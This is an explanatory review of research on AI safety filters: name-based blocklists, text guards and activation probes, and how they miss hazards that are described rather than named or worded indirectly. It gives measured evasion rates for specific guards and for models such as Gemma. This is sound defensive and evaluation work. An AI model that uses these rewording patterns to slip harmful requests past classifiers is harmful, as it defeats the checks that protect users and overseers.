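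### When the model can't combine the facts

Researchers who train small models from scratch know exactly which facts were in the training data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained eight-layer models on invented facts and some combinations of them. The models could answer new two-hop questions only if the fact needed for the second hop had already been used as a second hop in training. Even when they failed, their activations contained the middle entity by the fifth layer, but the upper layers couldn't use it. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the model failed to identify what the question described, and a probe could still have something to detect.

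Zhang and colleagues also replaced the activations from one description of an entity with those from another description of the same entity. Early in training this usually made the answer wrong, but later the model still answered correctly most of the time. So in these small models, different descriptions of one thing gradually came to produce interchangeable activations. A probe would need this to treat "the author of *The Republic*" and "the teacher of Aristotle" alike, though the experiment didn't include a probe.

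Descriptions can also contain other descriptions. "The teacher of the author of the *Metaphysics*" leads to Plato by way of Aristotle. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models on chains of two, three and four hops and found that the models identified the intermediate entities in successively deeper layers. In the larger of their two datasets, three-hop questions needed ten times as many training examples as two-hop questions, and four-hop questions a hundred times as many. They also prove a lower bound on depth, which suggests that longer chains require more layers. Large commercial models have far more layers and data, but their number of layers is still fixed.

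### Signals for harm and for refusal

All of this concerns whether activations identify a thing. A safety probe usually looks for harm, and researchers have studied that signal separately. The harm direction is the difference between the average activations of harmful and harmless requests, scaled to length 1:

w = (m_harmful − m_harmless) / ‖m_harmful − m_harmless‖

A new request with activations x gets the score x · w. Suppose there are only two activations, and the averages are (3, 1) for harmful requests and (0, −3) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives w = (0.6, 0.8). A request with activations (2, 1) scores 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0. This is closer to the harmful average's score of 2.6 than to the harmless average's score of −2.4, so the request looks harmful.

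Like a trained probe, a harm direction can pick up irrelevant differences between its two sets of examples. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) had to strip the final punctuation from every prompt because all the harmful examples ended in a full stop and most of the harmless ones didn't.

A difference in activations that seems to reflect harm could easily reflect refusal instead, since models refuse most plainly harmful requests. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by reading activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the markers that a chat system adds after the instruction. Their most informative cases were harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.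 Activations at the end of the instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, regardless of the model's response, while those at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model refused.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the difference by intervention. They took harmless instructions, appended the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harm direction to the activations changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good evidence that the two directions do different things, although the result for the refusal direction is ambiguous, because "No" can be either a judgment that the instruction is harmless or a kind of refusal. In a discussion of the work, they describe "refusal" as mainly a functional label for a direction that makes the model produce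 words of refusal.

They built a filter, Latent Guard, from the harm signal. It correctly classified 75% of prompts that use persuasion to get past the safeguards of a Qwen2 model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's text guard. That is a large advantage for activations over text, but persuasion changes how somebody argues for a request, not whether they name its subject.

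A model's harm direction also varies with how it is computed and with the kind of harm. Llorente-Saguer computed directions from the highest activations across a request's tokens and from the last token of the prompt. Both separated harmful from harmless requests well, but at the same layer they were 73° apart on average, where 90° would mean they had nothing in common. Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions vary by category of risk. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) fits separate probes for different kinds of harm and then extracts the dominant direction among them. So a general harm probe could respond strongly to one kind of described hazard and weakly to another, even if the model's activations represented both.

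### Why a readable name may not raise a flag

The experiments on names and on harm don't show that a harm probe will flag a request whenever a decoder can recover the name it leaves out. Even if a decoder recovers "Plato" from the pupil's request, the school's probe computes one score from a fixed set of weights, and those weights may give little importance to the directions that carry the information about Plato. That information may also be present at only a few tokens, and a probe that averages over the whole request would then dilute it. The score also has to pass a threshold that very few harmless requests reach. Even on ordinary harmful requests, most of which are blunt, Llorente-Saguer's plain difference of averages had an AUROC of 0.975 but a recall of only 71% at a 1% false-positive rate. Softer wording can lower the harm score further, whether or not the request uses a name.

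A direct test would be to train a probe on requests that name a hazard, then replace the names with descriptions and measure the probe's recall at a fixed false-positive rate. Nobody seems to have published this test. The two-hop studies used harmless facts, and the studies of harm directions didn't vary whether a request named its subject.

A probe also can't detect a connection that the model hasn't made. Often this does no harm, because the chatbot then can't write the essay either. But the model may make the connection only after it starts to reply. GPT-4o answered 92.8% of the shortcut-free questions when it could write out its steps, but only 7.6% when it had to answer at once. A probe that reads only the request would miss anything the model works out while writing. A probe that also scores the reply could detect it, although by then a text filter may find the name too.

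## Filters on names, and people or characters who are described instead

The closest public examples of filters that block a name but not a description come from ChatGPT and image generators. For a time, ChatGPT would not write certain people's names. Some image generators refuse to draw a character by name but will draw it from a description.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

Around the start of December 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write "David Mayer". According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024), the chatbot would start to answer "Who is David Mayer?", then delete its text and show an error message. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same error for two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Felton (2024), in *ChatGPT Won't Say The Name "David Mayer"*, also listed Brian Hood,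 David Faber and Guido Scorza.

This looks like a keyword filter. Felton found that ChatGPT would repeat "David Meyer", which differs by one letter. It would also write "David de Rothschild", although many users suspected that the block was about David Mayer de Rothschild, of the banking family. The filter seems to have been separate from the model. The Express Tribune's *Bizarre ChatGPT bug prevents its from mentioning the word ‘David Mayer’* reports that one user got the name through OpenAI's API, the connection that other companies' software uses. The filter probably checked replies, because answers vanished partway through. 404 Media also reported an error when the request contained the name only in reverse, so that the ordinary spelling would have appeared only in the reply.

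OpenAI first said ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy. OpenAI later said a tool had "mistakenly flagged this name", and it fixed the problem within days. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that the other five names still caused the error after the fix, and OpenAI did not explain why. Some of these people had complained publicly that ChatGPT invented accusations against them, but Zittrain said he had never asked OpenAI to exclude him.

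Nobody outside OpenAI has established which David Mayer the filter was for, if any. One candidate was a theatre professor in Manchester who died in 2023. Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, a reprinted New York Times report, says a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used his name as an alias. The professor's family said this had disrupted his travel, payments and letters for years. OpenAI would not say whether his case was connected to the block. The watch list had the same weakness as a keyword filter, since it matched a name and so affected the wrong person.

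So a keyword filter for a person blocks everybody who shares the name, and it misses the intended person when somebody refers to him another way. The ChatGPT reports are good evidence of the first mistake but weaker evidence of the second, because the reporters tried other spellings and versions of the names and did not try descriptions. Presumably, a question that described one of these men would have passed, and the error message would have appeared only if ChatGPT wrote his name in the reply. A text guard or a probe could in principle tell two David Mayers apart, but only if the conversation indicates which one the user means.

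OpenAI now has a formal process for such cases. On its page *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, it asks applicants for proof of identity, the details they want removed and links to the chats where those details appeared. The company then weighs privacy against the public interest. It doesn't explain on the page how ChatGPT withholds the information afterwards, so it isn't clear whether keyword filters are still used for this.

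### Characters drawn from descriptions

Image generators provide better measurements, because researchers can send the same request with and without the name and compare the pictures. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 50 famous copyrighted characters. The researchers used GPT-4V, a model that can process images, to judge whether each picture contained a recognisable character. Its judgements matched those of the majority of human judges on 82.5% of 200 sampled pictures.

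Playground v2.5, a freely available image model, produced about 30 of the 50 characters from their names. It produced between 21 and 24, depending on the experiment, from 60-word descriptions of their appearance that left out the names. Short lists of associated words worked almost as well. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 blocked requests that used the names but drew some of the characters from descriptions, though He and colleagues don't report how often.

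They also tried misspelt names. Changing one random letter cut the number of characters the image model generated from about 30 to 8, and changing three letters cut it to 1. Since the model mostly failed to recognise misspelt names, catching misspellings too would have improved a name filter only a little here, and descriptions were a bigger gap than misspellings.

He and colleagues then tested two defences. Prompt rewriting uses a language model to turn the user's request into a more generic one before the image model receives it. A negative prompt lists things that the picture should not contain. At each step of generation, the image model makes one prediction p from the prompt and another, n, from the negative prompt, and combines them:

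prediction used = n + s · (p − n)

Here s is a number greater than 1 (3 for Playground). The result exaggerates whatever distinguishes the prompt from the negative prompt. For example, if a feature has a value of 1 in p and 0.6 in n, the combined value is 0.6 + 3 × 0.4 = 1.8.

The table gives the average number of characters, out of 50, that GPT-4V recognised in Playground's pictures:

| Prompt | No negative prompt | Negative prompt: the name | Negative prompt: the name and ten associated words |
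|---|---|---|---|
| The character's name | 30.3 | 23.7 | 20.7 |
| The name after rewriting | 14.3 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| A description | 21.0 | 10.3 | Not reported |

The well-known drop from 30 to 4 applies to requests that started with a name. For requests that started with a description, the reported drop is from 21 to about 10, with a negative prompt and no rewriting. Neither defence had much effect on how well the picture matched the general kind of figure the user wanted.

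Rewriting may work imperfectly because it replaces a name such as "Mario" with details about how the character looks, and those details can still lead the image model to draw him. When rewriting failed, the new prompt contained on average 0.67 of the five words most associated with the character, compared with 0.39 when it succeeded.

To put the right name in the negative prompt, a system has to work out which character a description refers to. This was an assumption that He and colleagues checked by testing whether text filters could at least tell that a prompt described some character. They collected 200 descriptions of copyrighted characters and 200 ordinary image prompts. A language model that was simply asked whether the text resembled a copyrighted character had a recall of 93.7% and a false-positive rate of 3.3%. A second filter, which compared each prompt with a stored collection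 of descriptions, had a recall of 91.3% and a false-positive rate of 4.4%.

This is good evidence that text filters can catch indirect references to famous things when the descriptions are detailed. It doesn't show how well they would handle obscure things or short descriptions. The ordinary prompts were also easy cases, because He and colleagues didn't choose them to resemble the characters. Even so, a 3.3% false-positive rate would be far too high for a filter that refuses requests, though it might be tolerable if the filter only added a negative prompt.

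### Fourteen image generators in 2026

Two years later, the gap between names and descriptions remained. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 image models, 11 of them commercial, in March 2026. Its 1,809 prompts covered 201 celebrities, characters and company logos. A third of the prompts used the name. The rest listed visual features or described the subject's appearance, and an automatic check removed any of these that leaked the name or a known alias.

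Two Amazon models and one from Runway refused about 80% of prompts that used names, and most of the prompts they accepted were for logos. Across all 14 models, the average refusal rate for prompts that used descriptions instead was only 7% to 8%. The two rates cover different sets of models, though, and the second includes three open models that refused nothing. Without them, the average would be about 9% to 10%.

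The published totals allow a fairer comparison for one model, Amazon's Titan Image G2, which was the strictest in the study. It refused about half of all 1,809 prompts, or roughly 905. If it refused 80% of the 603 prompts with names, or about 480, then it also refused about 420 of the 1,206 descriptions, or 35%. So it apparently refused many descriptions, but at less than half the rate it refused names.

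The generators refused few descriptions, but on average only 27% to 28% of descriptions led to an image with a recognisable character, person or logo, so most accepted descriptions produced nothing for a filter to catch. This figure is rough, because the model that judged the images was right only 67.7% of the time on a separate test set and tended to report characters that weren't there. The refusal rates don't have this problem, since they come from the generators' own error codes.

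Across all prompts, the models produced well-known subjects 1.7 times as often as less-known ones but refused requests for them only 1.2 times as often. This fits the earlier evidence that language models are better at identifying widely discussed things from descriptions.

The findings about characters apply to hazards only by analogy. The descriptions in both studies specify how a character looks, so an image model could produce a recognisable figure by drawing the listed features, without identifying the character. A request for an essay on "the author of *The Republic*" lists no such features, and the chatbot has to know whom the phrase refers to. Companies also block cartoon characters mostly for legal reasons, and may accept more misses than they would for a dangerous agent. The studies show that commercial filters can be much stricter about names than about descriptions, but the rates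 they report don't carry over to hazards.

### A word list against a filter on the text encoder

These tests don't examine how each company's filter works. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) compared filters of known types. Its own filter, unrelated to the language-model filter of the same name, takes its input from the text encoder, the part of an image generator that turns a prompt into vectors. The filter is close to a probe because it uses activations that the generator computes anyway, but it compares them with a list of blocked concepts, which the operator can change without retraining the filter.

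For each concept c on the list, the filter computes one vector for the concept, h(c), and one for the prompt, h(p, c), which gives more weight to the words most relevant to c. It blocks the prompt if, for any c,

1 − cos(h(c), h(p, c)) < γ

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and γ is a threshold. The quantity on the left is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

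To train the filter, Liu and colleagues had a language model write prompts around 578 harmful concepts and then rewrite each prompt to remove the concept. They kept another 145 concepts for testing. In one test the harmful prompts contained the listed concept, and in another they used a synonym instead. Half of the test prompts were harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Filter | Training concepts, original word | Training concepts, synonym | New concepts, original word | New concepts, synonym |
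|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 80.5% | 54.9% | 89.5% | 48.2% |
| Language model, 7 billion parameters | 74.7% | 76.4% | 74.6% | 75.7% |
| Latent Guard | 86.8% | 82.8% | 86.7% | 82.4% |

The word list was the best filter for new concepts when the prompt used the listed word, but it was no better than guessing when a synonym replaced it. Latent Guard's score fell by only about four percentage points with synonyms. The language model's score didn't fall, as expected, because it never received the list and judged only whether each prompt was unsafe. It was also a small general-purpose model not specifically trained as a guard, so its lower scores don't show that text guards are worse in general.

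When Liu and colleagues replaced the concepts with text optimised to fool the encoder, the language model was 86.7% correct on the training concepts, against 82.9% for Latent Guard. So a filter on activations can share the weaknesses of the component it relies on. Latent Guard was much faster, though, adding about a millisecond per prompt with all 578 concepts on its list, while the language model took 383 milliseconds.

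Latent Guard was trained on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, and without the harmless versions its AUROC on synonyms fell from 0.914 to 0.607. The encoder presumably gave synonyms similar vectors, so what the filter learned about one word carried over to others, even though pairs that differ only in one concept could have taught it to rely on the exact word. Still, removing half of the concepts from its list cut accuracy on a separate public dataset from 79.4% to 60.0%.

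Synonyms are much easier for a filter to catch than descriptions, because connecting "thinker" with "philosopher" takes only vocabulary. Descriptions depend on facts, and text encoders for image models, which learn from captions, may not contain many of those facts.

Alibaba's *InGuard* (2026) develops the same approach for newer image models. One classifier screens the text encoder's output, a second component adjusts the vectors of doubtful prompts to make the picture safe, and a third checks the picture partway through generation. Across five models, 97.9% to 98.8% of results on its benchmark counted as safe.

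But that benchmark can't measure recall on descriptions, because its harmful character prompts all name one of five characters, such as Elsa or SpongeBob. Prompts that describe a lookalike without naming the character count as harmless, so flagging them counts as an error. He and colleagues counted similar prompts as ones a filter should catch if they led to a recognisable character. Neither choice is wrong, since a company might want to block a character but allow figures that merely resemble it. However, a filter tuned for one benchmark could do badly on the other.

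### Real people, and checks on the finished picture

A description can also produce a real person's likeness. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that an early version of the model occasionally drew public figures whom the user had not named. In response, OpenAI had ChatGPT refuse some requests, added public figures to its blocklist, and introduced a classifier that removes images of public figures after generation. Unlike the longer blocklist, the classifier can help when the user never typed a name.

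An image check only needs to recognise the face, whether the user gave a name, a description or neither, because the image model has already turned the prompt into a picture. The check also has an advantage over a filter on a chatbot's reply, since a reply can discuss Plato without identifying him, but a recognisable portrait has to look like him.

Image checks can fail to recognize a person or character, as the error rates of the automatic judges above suggest. Checking only the finished picture also wastes the computing time used to generate any picture that is blocked. InGuard checks unfinished pictures, which avoids at least half of the generation steps for the requests it stops.

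An image model's output still needs checking after its training images have been filtered. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives examples from a model whose training images were all Creative Commons photographs, with no copyrighted pictures of Marvel, Disney or Lucasfilm characters. The model still drew a recognisable Spider-Man and Mickey Mouse when prompts named them.

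Current systems check both the prompt and the result. Hoag and colleagues note that Google's guidelines describe safeguards for celebrities at both stages. For video, OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* lists checks on prompts, video frames, audio transcripts and written descriptions of the finished scene. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* adds that OpenAI set stricter rules for video than for still images because video adds realism, motion and sound.

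OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) warns that greater realism could make deepfakes of real people more convincing, and says that political, sexual or otherwise sensitive deepfakes break OpenAI's rules. A language model first checks the request, a job that safety classifiers did in *ChatGPT Images 2.0*. A second model, trained to reason about the user's intent and OpenAI's policies, then checks all the text and images that go into the generator, and then the finished picture.

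OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. With the main model, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe image, the filters blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to an unsafe image that the user would have seen. About one in 21 of the prompts that didn't lead to a safe image therefore got past the filters. In the category that includes fabricated or compromising depictions of real people, along with religious figures and several other things, 1.64% of prompts got past the filters, or about one in 16 of those that didn't lead to a safe image. OpenAI doesn't report separate results for prompts that named a person and prompts that described one, or how many images only the final check caught.

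## What happens when the same harmful request is worded less directly

Karne's experiment is the closest thing to a direct comparison of text guards and probes on reworded chatbot requests. It varies explicitness, meaning how plainly a request states its aim, but not whether the request names its subject. In the school's case, it would compare "Write my essay on Plato" with "I wonder what an essay on Plato might look like", not with "Write my essay on the author of *The Republic*".

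All versions of a request had to ask for the same thing, with the same targets and level of detail. The softer versions avoid explicit words for harm, so some of them may no longer name the hazard, but Karne didn't count how many.

### Three versions of each request

Karne started with 714 requests from three public collections of harmful prompts (Aegis 2.0, HarmBench and StrongREJECT) and kept 647 of them. Each request has an indirect, a direct and a blunt version, one of which is the original. A language model wrote the other two. Only 14 originals counted as indirect, so nearly all of the indirect versions are a model's approximation of how a person might soften a request.

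Two language models, one of which had also done most of the rewriting, checked that every version asked for the same thing and scored its explicitness from 1 to 10. The averages were 3.3 for indirect versions, 6.2 for direct and 9.1 for blunt. Two people then checked 100 sets. They judged that the versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of sets, respectively, and picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. They put all three versions in the intended order in only 38% and 33% of sets, compared with 17% by chance, mostly because they rated the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. The distinction between indirect requests and the other two is therefore fairly reliable, but the one between direct and blunt requests is not.

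The indirect versions were not only less explicit but also longer, with a median of 46 tokens, compared with 20 for direct versions and 32 for blunt ones. They could also use a hypothetical question or a pretext. Some of the effect may come from this extra framing.

The set also leaves out some requests relevant to dangerous agents. Of the 67 requests that Karne dropped, the rewriting model refused to handle 29, most of them biological.

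### What the chatbot answered

Tests of filters usually count every harmful request equally. Karne argues that a filter adds nothing when it flags a request the chatbot would have refused, so it should be judged by its recall on requests the chatbot would answer. This goes slightly too far, since refusals are unreliable and a filter can catch a request that the chatbot fails to refuse. But a filter that catches only what the model refuses is clearly much less useful than its overall recall suggests.

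Karne sent every version of each request eight times to Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, and counted a request as answered if at least one reply gave harmful help. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones, 340 of the indirect ones and 60 in their original wording.

Gemma refused 344 requests all eight times when they were blunt but answered a softer version of each. This count is above 340 because it includes a few requests that Gemma answered only in the direct version. These cases matter most because the wording alone determined whether the user got help.

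Any tendency for softer requests to get less harmful answers explains little of the effect. Karne graded the replies as answers to the original request, and two automatic graders agreed that at least one reply was harmful for 297 of the 344 requests (86%). Two people who graded samples of the replies rated 198 of 198 and 194 of 200 as harmful. A second chatbot, Qwen3-32B, answered even more requests, 482 indirect and 27 blunt.

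### What the filters caught

Karne tested four text guards that received only the request: Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a 120-billion-parameter model that reasons about a written policy before it decides. The three filters on Gemma's activations were a linear probe at the last token of the request, an attention probe that learns which tokens to give more weight, and a version of Latent Guard, the filter that Zhao and colleagues built from a model's harm signal. Both probes were trained on 3,000 labelled prompts. Each filter flagged 1% of ordinary prompts at its threshold, which stayed the same for all three wordings.

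For each filter, the table shows the share of all 647 requests it flagged, its recall on indirect requests that Gemma refused, and its recall on those that Gemma answered. The last column shows how many of the 344 requests had a version that the filter did not flag and Gemma answered.

| Filter | Indirect flagged | Direct flagged | Blunt flagged | Recall, refused indirect | Recall, answered indirect | Missed, of 344 |
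|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 43% | 79% | 94% | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 45% | 94% | 99% | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 72% | 87% | 66% | 24% | 261 |

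Llama Guard 3 caught 94% of the blunt requests but only 4% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. The activation probes did better than every text guard on indirect requests that Gemma refused, but worse than every text guard except Llama Guard 3 on those that Gemma answered. We would expect this if a probe misses the same harmful requests as the model whose activations it uses.

This problem doesn't show up in AUROC. On indirect requests, the attention probe had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.85 for Qwen3Guard and 0.86 for gpt-oss-safeguard, but it missed more of the 344 requests than either of them.

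The wording would matter less than it seems if Gemma answered the milder requests and the filters flagged the more severe ones. To test this, Karne split the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. In every category, the text guards' average recall was still higher on requests Gemma refused than on those it answered, by a factor of 1.13 to 1.88. Severity could still vary within a category, but it can't explain why rewording a single request changes the result.

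A looser threshold helps some filters a lot. If every filter may flag 10% of ordinary prompts, WildGuard misses 39 of the 344 and the attention probe misses 93, but Llama Guard 3 still misses 272. The counts also depend heavily on which ordinary prompts a developer uses to set the threshold. When Karne reset the thresholds on a different public collection of chatbot conversations, still letting each filter flag 1% of prompts, WildGuard's misses rose from 177 to 258 and the attention probe's from 259 to 328. Even so, every filter did better on refused requests than on answered ones.

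A linear probe that averaged activations over all the tokens in the request missed 316 of the 344 requests, while the probe at the last token missed 270. Averaging may have diluted the signal, although the two probes also used different layers.

None of these filters checked Gemma's replies. An exchange classifier would receive the harmful answer as well as the mildly worded question, so it might catch many of the requests that these filters missed.

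### Using several filters together

Karne tried all 21 pairs of the seven filters, flagging a request if either filter flagged it. The best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But combining filters also combines their false alarms, and this pair flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts. At that same rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone misses 116, so the second filter contributes very little.

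When a pair of filters has to stay within 1% in total, both thresholds must be stricter. The best pair then missed 163, more than the best single filter, and all seven together missed 184. When the scores of two filters were averaged instead, only one pair beat gpt-oss-safeguard, with 133 missed.

Karne concludes that the filters miss the same requests. If two filters missed requests independently, the number that both miss would be

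expected misses = 344 · (a / 344) · (b / 344)

where a and b are the numbers that each one misses alone. For example, two filters that each miss half of the 344 would both miss about a quarter of them, or 86. At the stricter thresholds, 15 of the 21 pairs missed more than this formula predicts. However, the excess was never more than 23 requests. The attention probe and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 201 together, almost exactly the 203 expected, and they still did worse than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. So most of the disappointment comes from having to share a small allowance of false alarms, and only some of it from a common blind spot.

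A cascade can use a first filter that flags 10% of ordinary prompts. At that threshold, the attention probe would pass 251 of the 344 requests to the second filter. How many the cascade caught would then depend on the second filter, and Karne didn't test this arrangement.

### How the harm signal changes with the wording

Karne proposes that the chatbot and the filters fail on the same requests because both treat explicitness as a sign of harm. For the first piece of evidence, Karne measured how far each request lies along Gemma's harm direction, the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests. The distances are in standard deviations (SD) above the average for ordinary prompts.

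Softening the wording of the 344 requests without changing their meaning lowered their scores by an average of 3.8 SD, and the signal for refusal fell by 5.7 SD. Blunt requests that Gemma refused scored 4.9 SD on average, compared with 3.1 SD for the indirect requests it refused and 1.2 SD for those it answered. Latent Guard flags anything above 2.1 SD, a threshold between the two averages for indirect requests.

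Softer wording had a similar effect inside the text guard Qwen3Guard, where the softer versions of the 344 requests scored 2.1 SD lower along the guard's own harm direction than the blunt versions. The guard never receives Gemma's activations, so the two models seem to have developed this sensitivity to wording separately during training.

These measurements show only that the harm signal and the verdicts fall together. To test whether explicitness changes the verdict, Karne shifted Qwen3Guard's activations for indirect requests towards the values typical of blunt ones, without changing the text. The test used requests that Gemma had answered, and Karne set the size of the shift using a separate half of the requests. A full shift equals the average distance between the activations for an indirect request and those for its blunt version.

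Three controls help to explain the result. One removed the part of the shift that lies along the guard's harm direction. Another computed the shift from indirect and blunt versions of harmless prompts, so that it contained no harmful material at all. The last was a shift of the same size in a random direction. The table gives the share of requests that the guard flagged:

| Size of shift | Towards blunt wording | Same, without the harm direction | From harmless prompts only | Random direction |
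|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| One-fifth | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| Half | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| Full | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

The random shift had almost no effect, so the guard wasn't just reacting to any disturbance. The shift from harmless prompts is the most informative, because it made the guard flag nearly everything even though it reflects only how directly people ask for harmless things.

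It's less clear that explicitness works separately from the harm signal. The shift from harmless prompts also raised the guard's harm score, by about as much as the original shift did, which suggests that the "harm direction" is partly a bluntness direction. Removing that direction left much of the effect, but Karne acknowledges that other directions may also carry information about harm. Karne also tested only one guard and didn't shift the activations behind any probe.

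### Retraining a text guard

If a guard's score depends too much on wording, it might help to train it on the same request in several wordings. Karne did this with Qwen3Guard, using 450 of the requests for training and the other 197 for testing. Gemma answered the indirect version of 105 of the test requests.

The experiment compared several sets of training data. Some included hard negatives, which are harmless prompts chosen because they resemble harmful ones. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. The "alarming words" column covers harmless prompts such as the question about killing a Python process. The last column shows average recall on 24 other sets of harmful prompts, including persuasive rewrites and jailbreaks.

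| Added training data | Recall, answered indirect | Harmless indirect flagged | Harmless with alarming words flagged | Recall on other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| The same, plus hard negatives | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
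| The same, plus hard negatives | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% |

(Every set except the first also contained harmless prompts, in ordinary wording unless the table gives three.)

Training the guard on harmful requests in three wordings almost solved the problem of missed indirect requests. But all the added indirect examples were harmful, so the guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm and flagged 16% of harmless indirect prompts. Adding harmless prompts in the same three wordings reduced that rate to about 1%, and recall fell only to 89%.

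Adding hard negatives to reduce false alarms did more harm than good. Karne took them from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, many of which mention something alarming indirectly. When Karne added them to the harmful requests in their original wording, recall on answered indirect requests fell to 4%, apparently because the guard had learned to associate indirect wording with harmless requests. When the training data also included all three wordings, recall on these requests stayed at 91%, but the improvement on the other 24 test sets disappeared.

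Even the best of these guards flagged 9.4% of harmless prompts with alarming words, up from 0.4% before training. Karne reduced this to 4.8% by adding more harmless prompts with such words, again in three wordings, and penalizing changes to the guard's scores on harmless prompts. Recall on answered indirect requests barely changed, at 88%, but recall on persuasive rewrites fell from 36% to 23%.

The same approach raised Llama Guard 3's recall from 5% to 90% when the retraining used both kinds of request in three wordings. But the retrained guard flagged 30% of harmless prompts with alarming words, or 13% when the retraining also used the extra prompts and the penalty. So retraining can fix most of this weakness, but the share of harmless prompts flagged afterwards varies a lot between guards.

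Karne's explanation is that a style of wording becomes a shortcut if it appears under only one label in the training data. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) describes a similar fault in guards that judge replies. It reports that refusals of harmful requests nearly always carry a harmless label in two training datasets, and that guards, including Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, come to treat the language of refusal as a sign of safety.

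A classifier could also learn to rely on hazard names if nearly all the harmful training examples contain them. Karne's results suggest that including named and described versions of hazards in both the harmful and harmless examples would help, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Whether retrained probes would do better

Karne retrained text guards but no probes, so the results don't show that text guards are better suited to indirect requests. Before retraining, Qwen3Guard caught 26% of the answered indirect requests and the two probes caught 21% and 22%. The guard's later improvement came from better training data, which might have helped the probes too.

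*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026), a follow-up study, partly answers this question. It tested 15 open models on 2,248 reworded prompts, 1,712 of them harmful. The rewordings included slang and misspellings, persuasive framing, and jailbreak-style wrappers, so they changed much more than how explicit the prompts were. The study didn't vary whether a prompt named the hazard.

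Mishra and colleagues compared each filter with the model's own refusals. They set the filter's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused, typically 4.5%, and then counted the harmful prompts it caught. The models refused 32% of the harmful prompts. Latent Guard caught 23%, and it caught fewer than the model refused for 13 of the 15 models. A linear probe trained on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples caught 31.5%, so with more training data, a probe roughly matched the models' refusals.

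After the linear probe was trained on the larger set of 4,000 examples, persuasive framing no longer lowered its AUROC. It still lowered Latent Guard's AUROC in every model, even with more examples. On persuasively framed prompts, the probe also beat a text classifier trained on the same examples by 0.11 in AUROC, with a clear advantage in all 15 models. This is the best evidence in the study that activations can improve detection when a request is less direct. Across all the rewordings, however, the text classifier caught 33%, about the same as the probe.

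Llama Guard 3 caught 40%, more than either of them, although it was by far the worst filter in Karne's test. The two studies used different prompts and allowed different numbers of false alarms, so a ranking from one may not hold elsewhere.

Mishra and colleagues also write out what a filter has to do to beat a model's own refusals:

gain = (1 − r) · c − r · m

The gain is (1 − r)c − rm, where r is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, c is the share of answered prompts that the filter catches, and m is the share of refused prompts that the filter misses. Only the first term can add to the gain, so any gain has to come from prompts that the model answers, as Karne argued. With r = 0.32, c = 0.18 and m = 0.06, the gain is 0.122 − 0.019, or about 10 percentage points.

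Those values are typical of Latent Guard when it uses the last token before the reply instead of the last token of the request. In that position it caught 44% of harmful prompts. But this is the position where Zhao and colleagues found the signal for refusal. To test how far the score follows a model's own decision, Mishra and colleagues looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. For models A and B they computed

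Π = π_A + π_B − 1

where π_A is the AUROC of A's harm score for predicting A's own refusals on these prompts, and π_B is the same for B. If both models produced identical scores, a score that predicted A's refusals well would predict B's equally badly, because B did the opposite on every prompt, and Π would be 0. A positive value means that each model's score follows its own decision.

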